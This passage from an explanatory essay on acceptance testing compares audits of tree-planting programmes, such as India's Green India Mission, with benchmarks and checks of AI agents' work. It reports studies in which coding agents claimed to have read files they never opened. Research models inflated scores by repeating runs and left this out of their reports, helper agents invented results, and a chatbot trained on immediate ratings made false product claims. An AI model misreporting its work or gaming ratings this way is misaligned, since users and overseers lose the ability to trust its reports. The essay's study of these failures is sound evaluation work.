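Two newer benchmarks try to measure whether a customer would accept the work. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode with maintainers of open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls some criteria "blockers" because a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the weighted criteria it meets.

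The grader runs ordinary tests on the code and limits how much of the project the agent may alter. If the agent writes its own tests, the grader runs them on the original faulty code, where they should fail. A language model judges qualities such as readability.

One task asks the agent to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was correct, but if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, the message would be split between two places. The maintainers made this a blocker. This requirement brings the test closer to the desired outcome, which is software that keeps working after other people change it. But it is hard to separate a quality standard from an overly strict test, because a customer who cares only about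 what the program prints today would call the solution correct.

The second version has 43% more blockers per task, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a related part of the code that the instruction didn't mention. At its launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% the next month, in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These are average scores, and an acceptable solution can lose points for minor faults, so the share of solutions that clear every blocker must be at least as high as the score.

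*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work, with 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Trained evaluators compare an AI system's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

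When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Some of the gain up to July came from a better working method. In the July tests, a second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for correction, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

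Neither benchmark measures what later happens to the work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that take time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking.

### Hidden tests, several graders or experts

Hidden tests take a lot of work to write but almost none to run again. They also give the same result every time, even when that result is wrong. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, Zhong and colleagues cut cheating almost to zero by hiding the tests, because a model can't fit its code to tests it hasn't seen. Hiding the tests also lowered the models' scores on the original tasks, which could be solved without cheating. Where hiding the tests lowers scores too much, they suggest letting models read the tests but not change them, although a model can still write code that recognises a visible test.

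Keeping a weak test secret doesn't fix it. The models in METR's study hadn't seen the SWE-bench tests while working, and maintainers would still have refused about half of the changes that passed. Secrecy is also lost once the answers are published and developers train new models on them, so Cognition keeps its FrontierCode tasks private. A forestry department can do something similar cheaply by choosing its inspection plots at random after the contractor has finished.

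Using several graders helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three graders misses a certain fault 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time, but if they all miss it in the same cases, the figure stays at 20%. For three copies of one AI model, the figure is likely to be closer to 20%.

A majority vote can make matters worse. In Wodehouse and Rayment's survey, 77% of government mangrove officers thought mudflats were suitable for planting. A panel of five such officers, picked at random and deciding by majority, would approve a mudflat about 92% of the time. A sponsor would do better to consult one ecologist who knows where mangroves grow than to add any number of officers.

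AI graders are cheaper than people but seem to miss some important faults. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task, and OpenAI compared their labels with those from AI agents working under a researcher. The kind of flaw that matters most to someone paying for the work is "low coverage", meaning that incomplete work could pass. The engineers most often chose that label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' review gave it to only 4.1%.

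The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the Remote Labor Index, found a similar weakness in an AI judge it had adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. On newer models, the judge got the ranking roughly right but overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost 3 and Opus 4.8's by about 2.5, as 新智元 reported. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model. An AI judge may therefore be good enough for choosing between two systems but not for deciding whether to pay for work.

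Experts can notice faults that nobody thought to put in a test, but using them takes a lot of time. If each of the 150 tasks in the first FrontierCode took 40 hours to prepare, the set took at least 6,000 hours. Epoch AI's staff graded AI systems on their own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that this took more work than most standard benchmarks but better represented real jobs.

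Experts are less consistent than they may appear. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but almost all the work they judged was unacceptable, so agreement was easy. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the projects would agree 95% of the time. The 94% figure is therefore weak evidence about close cases, which are more common now that the best system succeeds on two projects in five. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of repairs that had already been accepted, which is better evidence of how much experts disagree on close cases.

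For most work, the cheapest reliable method is to run hidden tests on everything and have an expert review a random sample of what passes. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 code changes and 800 pass. If a maintainer reads 50 of those and would reject 20, the company can estimate that about 320 of the 800 need more work. That is good reason to improve the tests before accepting the rest.

### Testing the test

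A sponsor can find many of these problems by trying the test on examples of known quality before any contractor or AI system starts work. In FrontierCode, each task's author tries to pass with a lazy or incorrect solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the expected one to see whether it fails. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that their scores come out in the right order. Zhong and colleagues ran a simpler check on their altered tests, which were supposed to reject both the original repair and a change that did nothing. On SWE-bench, they discarded the 8.8% of single-answer alterations and 3.4% of contradictory ones that accepted either one.

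The same approach works for trees and for software:

1. Collect good work of several kinds. A forester could use thriving plantations, including one with trees in clumps instead of rows. The library could use two correct repairs by different programmers.
2. Collect bad work, including no work at all. Useful examples are a dead plantation that someone refilled with seedlings last month, the library's original software, and the repair that handles only February 29, 2024.
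3. Write down which examples should pass, then give them to the inspectors or graders without saying which are which.
4. Count the good examples that fail and the bad ones that pass, and correct the test. If the one-date repair passes, add a check for February 29, 2028. If a correct repair fails because of a function's name, remove that requirement.
5. Repeat the trial with new examples, because the corrected test now fits the old ones. Use as many bad examples as the budget allows. Even if a test rejects all 20 of them, it could still be passing up to about 14% of similar bad work, at the usual 95% level of confidence.

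## Checking reported results

In many planting drives, the only people who apply the acceptance test are the ones who did the planting. The Turkish and Ethiopian governments, for example, announced survival rates for their own campaigns. In India, by contrast, government auditors visited planting sites and compared them with what forest departments had reported.

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Green India Mission* (2026), which reached Parliament in August 2026, audits the national programme of the same name, which aims to extend and improve the country's forests. The audit covers work in 16 states and territories. In 2014, the cabinet approved work on 2.8 million hectares by 2018. By March 2025, the programme had covered about 148,000 hectares, or 5% of that.

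### Four levels of monitoring

The mission's guidelines required monitoring at four levels. The table compares them with what the auditors found.

| Level | What the guidelines required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Villagers, the implementing body and the forest department monitor their own sites | Ten of the 16 states did not do this, and several others said they had but produced no records |
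| 2 | An outside agency reviews randomly chosen sites | Six of the seven states that had finished a planting cycle arranged reviews, one of them only in part |
| 3 | The mission's directorate compares satellite images with maps of the planted sites | The directorate had not done this by May 2024 |
| 4 | Foresters and a support organisation study a few pilot areas closely, including soil, water and wildlife | Twelve states did not do this |

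Outside review had the best record, but the reviewers weren't fully independent. In each state, the agency that managed the mission's money and reported its progress also recommended who should review the work. West Bengal's reviewers arrived before the first planting cycle had ended, too early to judge the results.

The directorate had promised in 2017 to do the satellite work itself, but it told the auditors that the work was the Forest Survey of India's responsibility. The environment ministry argued that the guidelines did not require monitoring at every level. In June 2025, the ministry launched an online portal for progress reports, but the portal was still not operating that September.

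The ministry and the states disagreed on how much land they had planted. Haryana reported about 7,400 hectares to the auditors, while the ministry's figure for Haryana was 1,300. In Kerala, the state's figure was 7,900 hectares and the ministry's was 12,300. The ministry blamed the differences on progress reports that the states had not sent. Missing reports could explain why the ministry's figure for Haryana was lower than the state's, but not why its figure for Kerala was higher.

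### Comparing the maps with satellite images

The ministry collected a digital map of each site's boundary but didn't check the maps. The auditors checked them with help from the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. They chose 170 sites, spread across nine states, that had been planted by March 2020, because younger trees are too small to show up in satellite images.

Seventeen of the maps were unusable. Eight had no proper boundary, and nine showed sites where the forest department had already done the work in an earlier year. The remaining 153 maps enclosed 1,807 hectares, although the states had reported only 1,305 hectares for those sites.

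The institute then examined images from 2016 to 2024. To find vegetation, it used a standard index,

NDVI = (N − R) / (N + R)

where N is the share of near-infrared light that the ground reflects and R is the share of red light. Leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared. A leafy patch that reflects 50% of the near-infrared and 8% of the red would score about 0.72, while bare soil that reflects 30% and 20% would score 0.2. A machine-learning model sorted the land into types, and the analysts looked for changes in tree cover that they could attribute to the mission.

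The auditors found such changes at 46 sites and none at the other 107. The 46 sites covered 561 hectares, but the changes were visible on only 179 of them. The auditors divided those 179 hectares by the 1,807 hectares on the maps to get 9.9%. If the planting took place only on the 1,305 hectares that the states had reported, the share would still be only 13.7%.

All 46 sites were in Odisha, Chhattisgarh and Madhya Pradesh. The audit's sample sizes imply that about half of the usable sites in those states showed a change (46 of 89), compared with none of the 64 in the other six states. The three states may have done better work, but the method may also have been worse at detecting trees elsewhere. Two-thirds of the 64 sites were in Uttarakhand, where the auditors found that foresters had planted under existing trees. Even healthy saplings would have been hard to see there by satellite.

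### What the images could miss

The auditors visited only six of the 107 sites without visible change, all of them in Uttarakhand. They found some plants at each one, with an average height between 30 and 76 centimetres six years after the recorded planting. Fire or landslides had damaged three of the sites, and weeds had overrun two. At one site, loose soil around the plants suggested that someone had put them in recently. A local forest officer said that the plantations had done well until his department handed them over to village councils.

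At three of the six sites, forest officials took the auditors to a different place from the one on the ministry's map. The satellite analysis had therefore covered at least partly the wrong land and was of little use for judging how those trees had grown.

By 2024, 70% of the sites had no tree cover that the analysts could see and attribute to the mission, and the ministry had no reliable way to confirm that work had taken place there. The auditors concluded that the lack of change indicated false claims by the states, but this evidence doesn't prove that nobody had planted anything.

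The 70% also doesn't apply to the whole mission. More than half of the 170 sites were in Odisha, and the auditors don't describe the sample as random. They sampled only work on wetlands and on damaged land such as scrub and abandoned mines, which made up about 12% of the area treated. They left out improvements to existing forest, which made up 77%, because it is hard to tell from images whether such work caused a change.

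### Walking the boundaries

Measuring a site on foot gives clearer evidence of false reporting because the result doesn't depend on how well the trees grew. In Uttarakhand, the auditors and forest officials walked the boundaries of 14 sites with a GPS device. The sites were listed in the ministry's files as 105 hectares in total, but the auditors measured 67. At Kandoi, the recorded area was 10 hectares and the auditors measured 1.75. The ministry replied that the larger outline belonged to the wider planning area around the site. The auditors rejected this explanation because both outlines were of the same plantation.

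The auditors could find some errors without visiting the sites. In one forest compartment in Chhattisgarh, earlier schemes had planted 213 of the 247 hectares, leaving 34, but the forest department reported planting another 195. In Andhra Pradesh, a 40-hectare plantation from 2017 completely covered a 10-hectare one from 2015. The ministry attributed overlaps in that state to badly calibrated GPS devices on neighbouring sites. Poor calibration could explain a narrow overlap along a shared edge, but it is less convincing when one site lies entirely inside another.

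Another case in Uttarakhand shows why a second official's signature may be weak evidence that trees were planted. A planting journal recorded 2,000 trees at a site where the auditors found only 30 to 40 planted saplings, all dead, and others dumped nearby. The local range officer promised to plant the site in the next monsoon. The state later insisted that the plantation existed and cited an inspection report by one of its own officers.

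### Area treated and forest gained

Press coverage of the audit described treated land as forest gained. The Wire reported that the mission had increased forest cover on 34,000 hectares, against a target of 1.4 million. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's press release, *Audit Report on Green India Mission Tabled* (2026), also describes the 34,000 hectares as an observed increase in forest cover.

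The number appears to be the area where work took place. In the audit, it is the sum of 18,250 hectares of damaged ecosystems, 1,700 hectares in and around towns, and 14,140 hectares on farms, along roads and in similar places, for a total of 34,090 hectares. Another 113,840 hectares received work meant to improve forest or wetlands. Together, the two figures equal the total area treated, 147,930 hectares, so they don't measure how much forest the mission added. The satellite sample suggests that the gain was much smaller than 34,000 hectares.

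A shortage of money explains most of the mission's failure to reach its target. The 2014 plan was to spend ₹130 billion. Other government schemes were supposed to provide ₹106 billion of this, but that money never arrived. The remaining ₹24 billion was the mission's own budget for four years. Over ten years, the mission received ₹11.5 billion, or 48% of its own budget and 9% of the full plan.

The plan allowed about ₹46,000 per hectare, so ₹11.5 billion would have paid for about 248,000 hectares. Even a perfectly specified and managed programme with that budget would have missed the target of 2.8 million hectares by more than 90%. The mission treated about 60% of what the money would have covered at the planned price. Rising prices could account for some of that gap, and part of the money went to other activities, such as cooking-gas connections. But underfunding doesn't explain why a site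 of less than two hectares was recorded as ten.

### Inspectors from elsewhere

An earlier audit of the state of Odisha, released in 2022, compared a planting journal with a drone survey. Down To Earth reported that the journal recorded 10,000 plants, but the survey found only 1,837 surviving, or 18%. The survey can't show how many of the other 8,163 died and how many were never planted. A drone could also miss small plants under grass or taller trees, so the true number of survivors might be somewhat higher.

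Aerial surveys in Odisha also showed that planters had concentrated on areas such as the edges of paths and left bare patches in the middle of the forest. An inspector who stayed on the path would have overestimated how well the forest had been planted. When the auditors and forest officers visited 41 plantations, they judged that 20 had failed and seven had partly succeeded.

In the 1970s, South Korea reportedly sent officials from one province to inspect tree planting in another. Visiting officials have no planting target in the province they inspect, so they have less reason to overlook dead trees. But if two provinces inspect each other, both can gain by being lenient. A central office could make this harder to arrange by assigning inspectors at random shortly before each visit. South Korea's bare hills became forest again, but households were also switching from firewood to coal, so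 the recovery is weak evidence that the inspections worked.

### AI systems that report on their own work

An AI agent usually ends a task with a written summary, and a busy user may read nothing else. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how far users can trust these summaries. They asked 12 leading agents to review sets of code files or documents, then compared each summary with the transcript of what the agent had done.

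In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open all the assigned files. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. So roughly half of all runs produced a misleading report. The researchers planted defects in the material, and agents that overstated their work missed them almost twice as often as agents that opened every file. Harder tasks may explain some of that difference, since the researchers didn't control which runs skipped files.

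A summary can also mislead by what it leaves out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model, giving each 3,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain once the researchers adjusted for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none.

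Both models had made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Suppose a method has no effect, and its score varies by chance around 50 with a standard deviation of 2. The best of ten runs will still average about 53, and a reader who sees only the best score would think the method had worked.

In the transcripts, both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both reports also described the new methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or borrowed from earlier work. Owen and Bye couldn't tell whether the models were cheating deliberately or confused, but in either case a person would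 have to check everything the models reported.

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which was probably in its training data. It didn't mention that method in its report, although it had searched the code for the method's name.

An agent can produce weak results and still report them accurately. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and a $3,000 budget for using the model. The original authors then graded the agents' papers on a six-point scale, where 1 is a strong reject, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1.

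These graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But their main complaints, such as broad conclusions drawn from a few small experiments, were about serious flaws rather than matters of taste.

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant sign that the agents had disguised these weaknesses by hiding or misrepresenting experiments. The agents started with ambitious claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Both papers would have passed a check for honesty, so a sponsor also needs someone to judge whether the work is good.

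The agents could submit drafts to a separate AI reviewer that received only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance, but it was milder than the human experts and usually returned a "weak reject". Its reviews listed many of the faults the experts found, but alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. The agents also used three outside AI review tools and gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

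Checking by another agent worked better for questions of fact. Each lead agent could delegate tasks to helper agents and was instructed to double-check their work. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which helpers had invented or misrepresented results. In each case, the lead agent caught the problem before the final draft.

Other evidence suggests that false research results occur beyond one experiment. R&D World reports that OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-5.6 acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that a review of 135 AI-generated papers found integrity problems in 84% of them and highlighted the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

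### Rules for an independent check

The sponsor should choose a reviewer before the work starts, and the reviewer should gain nothing from a favourable result. India's state agencies recommended their own reviewers, and the research agents relied too much on the most favourable reviews. Naming the reviewer in the specification can prevent both problems. The reviewer should see the original instructions and inspect the work before reading the contractor's or agent's summary, which might draw attention away from the weak parts.

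Reviewers also need the raw evidence. For a plantation, this would include the GPS track of someone walking the boundary, receipts for the seedlings and dated photographs from fixed points. For an AI agent, it would include the full transcript and the results of every run, even failed ones, stored where the agent can't alter them. Some checks are then easy to automate. If a user assigned 40 files for review and the agent opened only 26 according to the log, the review is incomplete, even if the agent reported finishing it. Opening a file doesn't prove that the agent examined it carefully, so a person should still read part of the work.

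Inspectors should pick sites at random from the whole list, and only after the department has submitted its final figures. Otherwise, the department could report accurately on the sites it expects them to visit and exaggerate the rest. The sponsor can also use the sample to correct the payment:

payment = c × R × (m / r)

where c is the price per hectare, R is the total area reported, r is the area reported for the sampled sites and m is the area the inspectors measured there. If a department reported 1,000 hectares and a random sample had the same error as the 14 sites in Uttarakhand, m / r would be 67 / 105 and the sponsor would pay for about 640 hectares. A department that doubled all its reported areas would double R but halve m / r, so it would earn nothing extra. With only a few sites, however, bad luck could cost an honest department money. The sponsor might therefore correct the payment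 only when the gap is too large to be chance.

A check also needs a record of conditions before the work, and preferably a comparison with similar land where nobody planted. The analysts in Bangalore compared each site with its own past, so some of the growth on the 179 hectares might have happened without the mission. An AI experiment also needs to compare the old and new methods using the same number of attempts for each. In the example with chance scores, the best of ten runs of the old method would also average about 53, so the apparent improvement would disappear.

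Finally, the sponsor should budget for checking from the start. Punjab's forest agency blamed its weak monitoring on a lack of funds. In Madhya Pradesh and Chhattisgarh, a government research council spent ₹35 million on two towers to measure how much carbon the forests absorbed, but arranged only a two-year warranty. Sensors failed, and the council couldn't afford to replace and recalibrate them all. The ministry said in July 2025 that the towers were working, but the auditors replied that the council had still not replaced the faulty sensors.

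Checking a sample can be inexpensive. The mission spent an average of about ₹78,000 per hectare, or ₹780,000 for a ten-hectare site. If an inspection cost ₹20,000, visiting a random tenth of the sites would add about 0.3% to the total. With AI agents, the limit is more likely to be skilled people's time. If an agent completes 200 tasks a week and each takes half an hour to check, checking them all would take 100 hours a week. Checking a random tenth would take ten hours, which a manager should put in someone's schedule before the agent starts.

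## Judging the work before the outcome is known

An honest inspection shows only what is on the ground that day. A forest department has to plan next year's planting long before this year's seedlings form a canopy, and a company has to decide whether to keep using an AI agent before it knows how well the agent's code will last. Both need an early indicator, which is something they can measure now and expect to predict the outcome. *A Crystal Ball for Forests*, from the World Bank-linked forestry programme PROFOR, gives the example of education, which people often use to predict future earnings.

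### Early signs of a lasting forest

Miller and Wahlén looked in the World Bank's forestry projects for measures that would predict later results, which they called predictive proxy indicators. Each one needed a plausible explanation of why it would do so. They found no measure good enough alone, so they proposed seven groups of two to four indicators. They also recommended secure land rights and lasting funding as signs that a project's gains would persist.

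Experts were asked to check the choice of indicators, because fully testing the indicators against later results would have cost too much. Expert opinion is a weak test here, since most mangrove officers mistakenly favoured planting on mudflats.

*Predicting the long-term social and ecological impacts of tree-planting programs* (Rana and Miller, 2021) compared early indicators with later outcomes, including more than a decade of vegetation change, at 23 randomly chosen public plantations in Kangra. Plantations did well when three conditions were all met: villagers had secure rights and benefited from the land, they monitored it and enforced the rules themselves, and the seedlings survived. Success included benefits for local people as well as more tree cover.

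One method is process tracing, in which a researcher studies a single plantation and looks for evidence of each step between the planting and the result. If villagers say that their guards kept goats out, the researcher might look for records of fines, talk to a herder who paid one, and check the young trees for bite marks.

Researchers use the other method, qualitative comparative analysis, to look for patterns across plantations. In its simplest form, they mark each condition as present or absent and group the plantations with the same combination. They might find that every plantation with secure rights, village guards and high survival did well, while those that lacked one or more of the three often failed. Comparing one condition at a time could miss this pattern, because guards may achieve little where villagers have no right to the grass being guarded.

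With 23 cases, such a pattern can easily be luck. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, or about three plantations for each. If half of all plantations succeed for unrelated reasons, any group of three has a one-in-eight chance of a perfect record, and the chance that at least one of eight such groups has one is about 66%. Process tracing offers some protection, since a plantation that succeeded by luck is less likely to show evidence of every step. But 23 plantations in one district can't show precisely how much each indicator matters or whether the same combination would predict success elsewhere.

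A larger study of the same district shows that the right indicator depends on the outcome. In *Using machine learning to uncover synergies between forest restoration and livelihood support*, Rana, Fischer and colleagues (2024) examined 377 of the 430 plantations mapped by Coleman and colleagues. Forest cover increased on 279 of them between 2001 and 2017, but 187 of those 279 provided little food, fodder, grazing or timber to local households. Increased forest cover was therefore a poor sign that villagers had benefited, although some villagers may have made little use of a plantation because they had other sources.

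The increase on 279 plantations doesn't contradict the finding that planting added no canopy on average, because forest cover might have increased anyway. An indicator can correctly predict which plantations will have more trees in ten years without showing that the planting made any difference.

Rana, Fischer and colleagues also tested 36 possible predictors. Plantations were more likely to gain forest and provide local benefits where villagers had a history of working together, which fits the earlier result about village monitoring. However, the researchers surveyed households in 2018 and 2019, after forest cover had changed. Cooperation would be useful as an early indicator only if it predicted success when measured at the start.

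### When an indicator can replace the outcome

Medical researchers call an early indicator a surrogate endpoint. In a cancer trial, for example, they may measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see how long patients live. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for relying on such a measure. If W records whether someone received the treatment, S is the indicator and Y is the outcome, then

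P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Once a researcher knows the indicator's value, learning who received the treatment should not change the prediction of the outcome. The usual way to meet this condition is for the treatment to affect the outcome only through the indicator.

Suppose two similar plots both have 70% of their seedlings alive after a year, but only one has a fence. If the fence provides no further benefit after that year, both plots have the same prospects, and the survival rate reflects the fence's full benefit. If the fence will keep goats out for another four years, the fenced plot has better prospects, and its survival rate understates the fence's benefit.

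A strong correlation between the indicator and the outcome isn't enough. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this practice on patients whose extra beats had already responded to the drugs. In results from 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide (8.3%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo (3.5%). The drugs probably also triggered fatal heart rhythms, which a count of extra beats did not capture.

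The condition can also fail when something else influences both the indicator and the outcome. Good soil helps seedlings survive their first year and grow for decades afterward. Past records will then show a close link between survival and canopy, but part of that link comes from the soil, so a project that raises survival on poor soil will gain less canopy than the records suggest. In the worst case, the indicator rises while the outcome falls. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring hidden causes like soil leads to overestimates of long-term effects.

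### Combining several indicators

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a way to combine several early indicators into one forecast. They use past cases, where the outcome is known, to estimate

h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

where E means the average, S is now a set of indicators, and X covers features that the treatment can't change, such as a plot's slope. The function h is the surrogate index. In a new randomised experiment, where the outcome is still years away, the estimated effect is

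E[h(S, X) | treated] − E[h(S, X) | untreated]

Suppose that in past projects, canopy cover after ten years was 0.4 percentage points higher for each extra percentage point of survival, and 0.2 points higher for each extra point in the share of land free from grazing. If a new fence raises survival by 10 points and the ungrazed share by 20, the forecast gain in canopy cover is 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 points.

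This forecast depends on three assumptions. The treated and untreated plots must have had the same prospects beforehand, which random assignment makes likely. The indicators, taken together, must satisfy Prentice's condition. The link between indicators and outcome must be the same in the new project as in the old ones, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

Using several indicators makes Prentice's condition more plausible because a treatment can work in several ways. Athey and colleagues give the example of an online advertisement. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them probably bought more. A misleading advertisement could attract as many clicks without selling anything, but a researcher who also measured time spent on the seller's website would be more likely to notice.

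The method was tested on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. Researchers had randomly assigned 5,445 people in Riverside county to the programme or a comparison group and followed them for nine years. Over that period, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

Athey and colleagues set the long-term Riverside results aside and tried to predict them. They built the index from 13,725 people in three other places and applied it to Riverside's first year and a half of data. The forecast was 6.1 points, close to the true effect. Assuming the early employment gain would last gave 11.7 points, almost twice the true effect, because much of the gain faded.

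The result is encouraging, but it depended on using enough early data. The index predicted a gain of 1.1 points from the first three months of data and 4.2 points from the first nine. Athey and colleagues could tell that a year and a half of data was enough because they already had the nine-year results.

Their data also showed that the comparability assumption didn't hold exactly. People in Riverside later worked slightly less than people elsewhere with the same early results. The forecast was accurate anyway, but a forecast for another programme might not be. When they dropped Prentice's condition and kept the other assumptions, the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

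In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested the method on nine long-running trials in developing countries. It underestimated positive effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, which would be $50 if people's incomes had a standard deviation of $1,000. The researchers suspect that the early data missed some of the ways the programmes helped people.

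The forecasts also looked more precise than the real long-term results, with standard errors about half the size. A sponsor should not read this as a sign of accuracy, because a standard error measures how much chance could have moved the estimate and doesn't account for the possibility that the indicators were the wrong ones.

### What online platforms have learned

Companies that run websites and apps have far more practice with early indicators than foresters do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, compared their experience. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and most end long before their long-term effects are visible.

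The experts mostly agreed that a change that helps in the short term rarely does harm in the long term. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, a decision based on two weeks of data would have matched one based on two months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that shorter tests are worth some loss of reliability because they let a company try more ideas. That argument is weaker for forests, because a forestry department may need years to discover and replace a failed plantation, while a company can undo a bad change to its website in a day.

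Two months is also too short to catch some effects that reverse later. For a randomly chosen group of users, Facebook stopped using some of its measures of content quality, including ones that detected clickbait. After one month, these users were more active than others by most metrics, but after two years they were less active. Sigerson and colleagues say reversals are more common for certain kinds of changes, including changes to content quality, some pricing experiments, and aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games.

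A company that wants to predict how many people will use its app in six months can count how many use it this week, and the experts said that elaborate indices often do little better. Foresters can't predict canopy cover the same way, because one-year-old seedlings have hardly any canopy.

Companies usually stop an experiment early if the results look very bad, so long experiments provide less evidence on whether early signs of harm are reliable. Forestry records may have a different gap, since people are less likely to revisit failed plantations.

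### How watering can break a forecast

An invented example shows how a reliable indicator can stop working. In a department's past projects, canopy cover after ten years was always 0.6 times the seedling survival rate after one year, so sites with 50% survival ended up with 30% cover.

The department now pays for each tree alive at the one-year inspection. A contractor waters the seedlings until the inspection is over, which raises survival from 50% to 80%. The department therefore forecasts 48% cover (0.6 × 80%). Without further watering, the extra trees die in the next dry season. Ten years later, cover is 30%, the same as it would have been if the contractor had never watered.

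| | No watering | Watering until the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after one year | 50% | 80% |
| Forecast cover after ten years | 30% | 48% |
| Actual cover after ten years | 30% | 30% |

Prentice's condition failed because knowing whether a site was watered changes the prediction of its cover, even for a given survival rate. At 80% survival, an unwatered site would have reached 48% cover, while a watered site reached 30%. Comparability failed too, because the ratio of cover to survival was 0.6 in the old projects and 0.375 (30 / 80) on the watered sites.

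Watering can keep a seedling alive until its roots reach deeper water. If half of the extra trees had lived, the site would have had the equivalent of 65% survival and reached 39% cover. The department would still have been too optimistic, but the watering would have added forest.

The payment helped to cause the failure. When nobody was paying for survival, high survival usually came from good soil, suitable species or village guards, all of which continued to help after the first year. Suppose the department pays $2.00 per living tree, so keeping an extra 30 of every 100 seedlings alive earns the contractor $60. The contractor could do this by choosing better sites and species, which would cost $45, or by watering until the inspection, which would cost $20. The profit would be $15 from the lasting improvement and $40 from the temporary one.

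An expert at the platform workshop described a similar problem. A company might find that people who use its app after seven days tend to still be using it after 60 days. If it then sends everyone a notification every seven days, more people will open the app on day seven, but opening it will no longer show that they like it.

Paying for trees alive at three or five years would make the trick harder, though a contractor could keep watering until then. The cost of watering would rise each year, and trees that lived that long would be more likely to have deep roots. The department could also count the trees again one dry season after the last watering. In the example, 50% would be alive at that count, and the forecast would fall back to 30%.

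### Feedback after simulated consequences

An AI system can also learn to improve an early indicator without improving the outcome. Developers often train chatbots on ratings that people give at the end of a conversation, before they have acted on the advice. A shopper may give a high rating to a chatbot that says a cheap television has every feature they want, then discover at home that it doesn't.

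In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a training method that delays the rating until after a simulated purchase. Their chatbots helped customers choose between three products. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. A second language model played the customer, decided what to buy and compared two chatbots' service. In ordinary training, this model gave its preference straight after the conversation, but under the new method it first learned whether the product met the customer's needs.

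The researchers scored the real benefit to the customer separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. A customer who paid $500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one was $400 would score 0.8.

During ordinary training, satisfaction rose while the real benefit fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot trained this way falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, while the chatbot trained with simulated consequences truthfully replied that none of the options had it.

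Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use chatbots trained in the two ways. Each person rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirements. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| | Rating straight after the conversation | Rating after a simulated purchase |
|---|---|---|
| People's first rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating once they knew the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
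| Average benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

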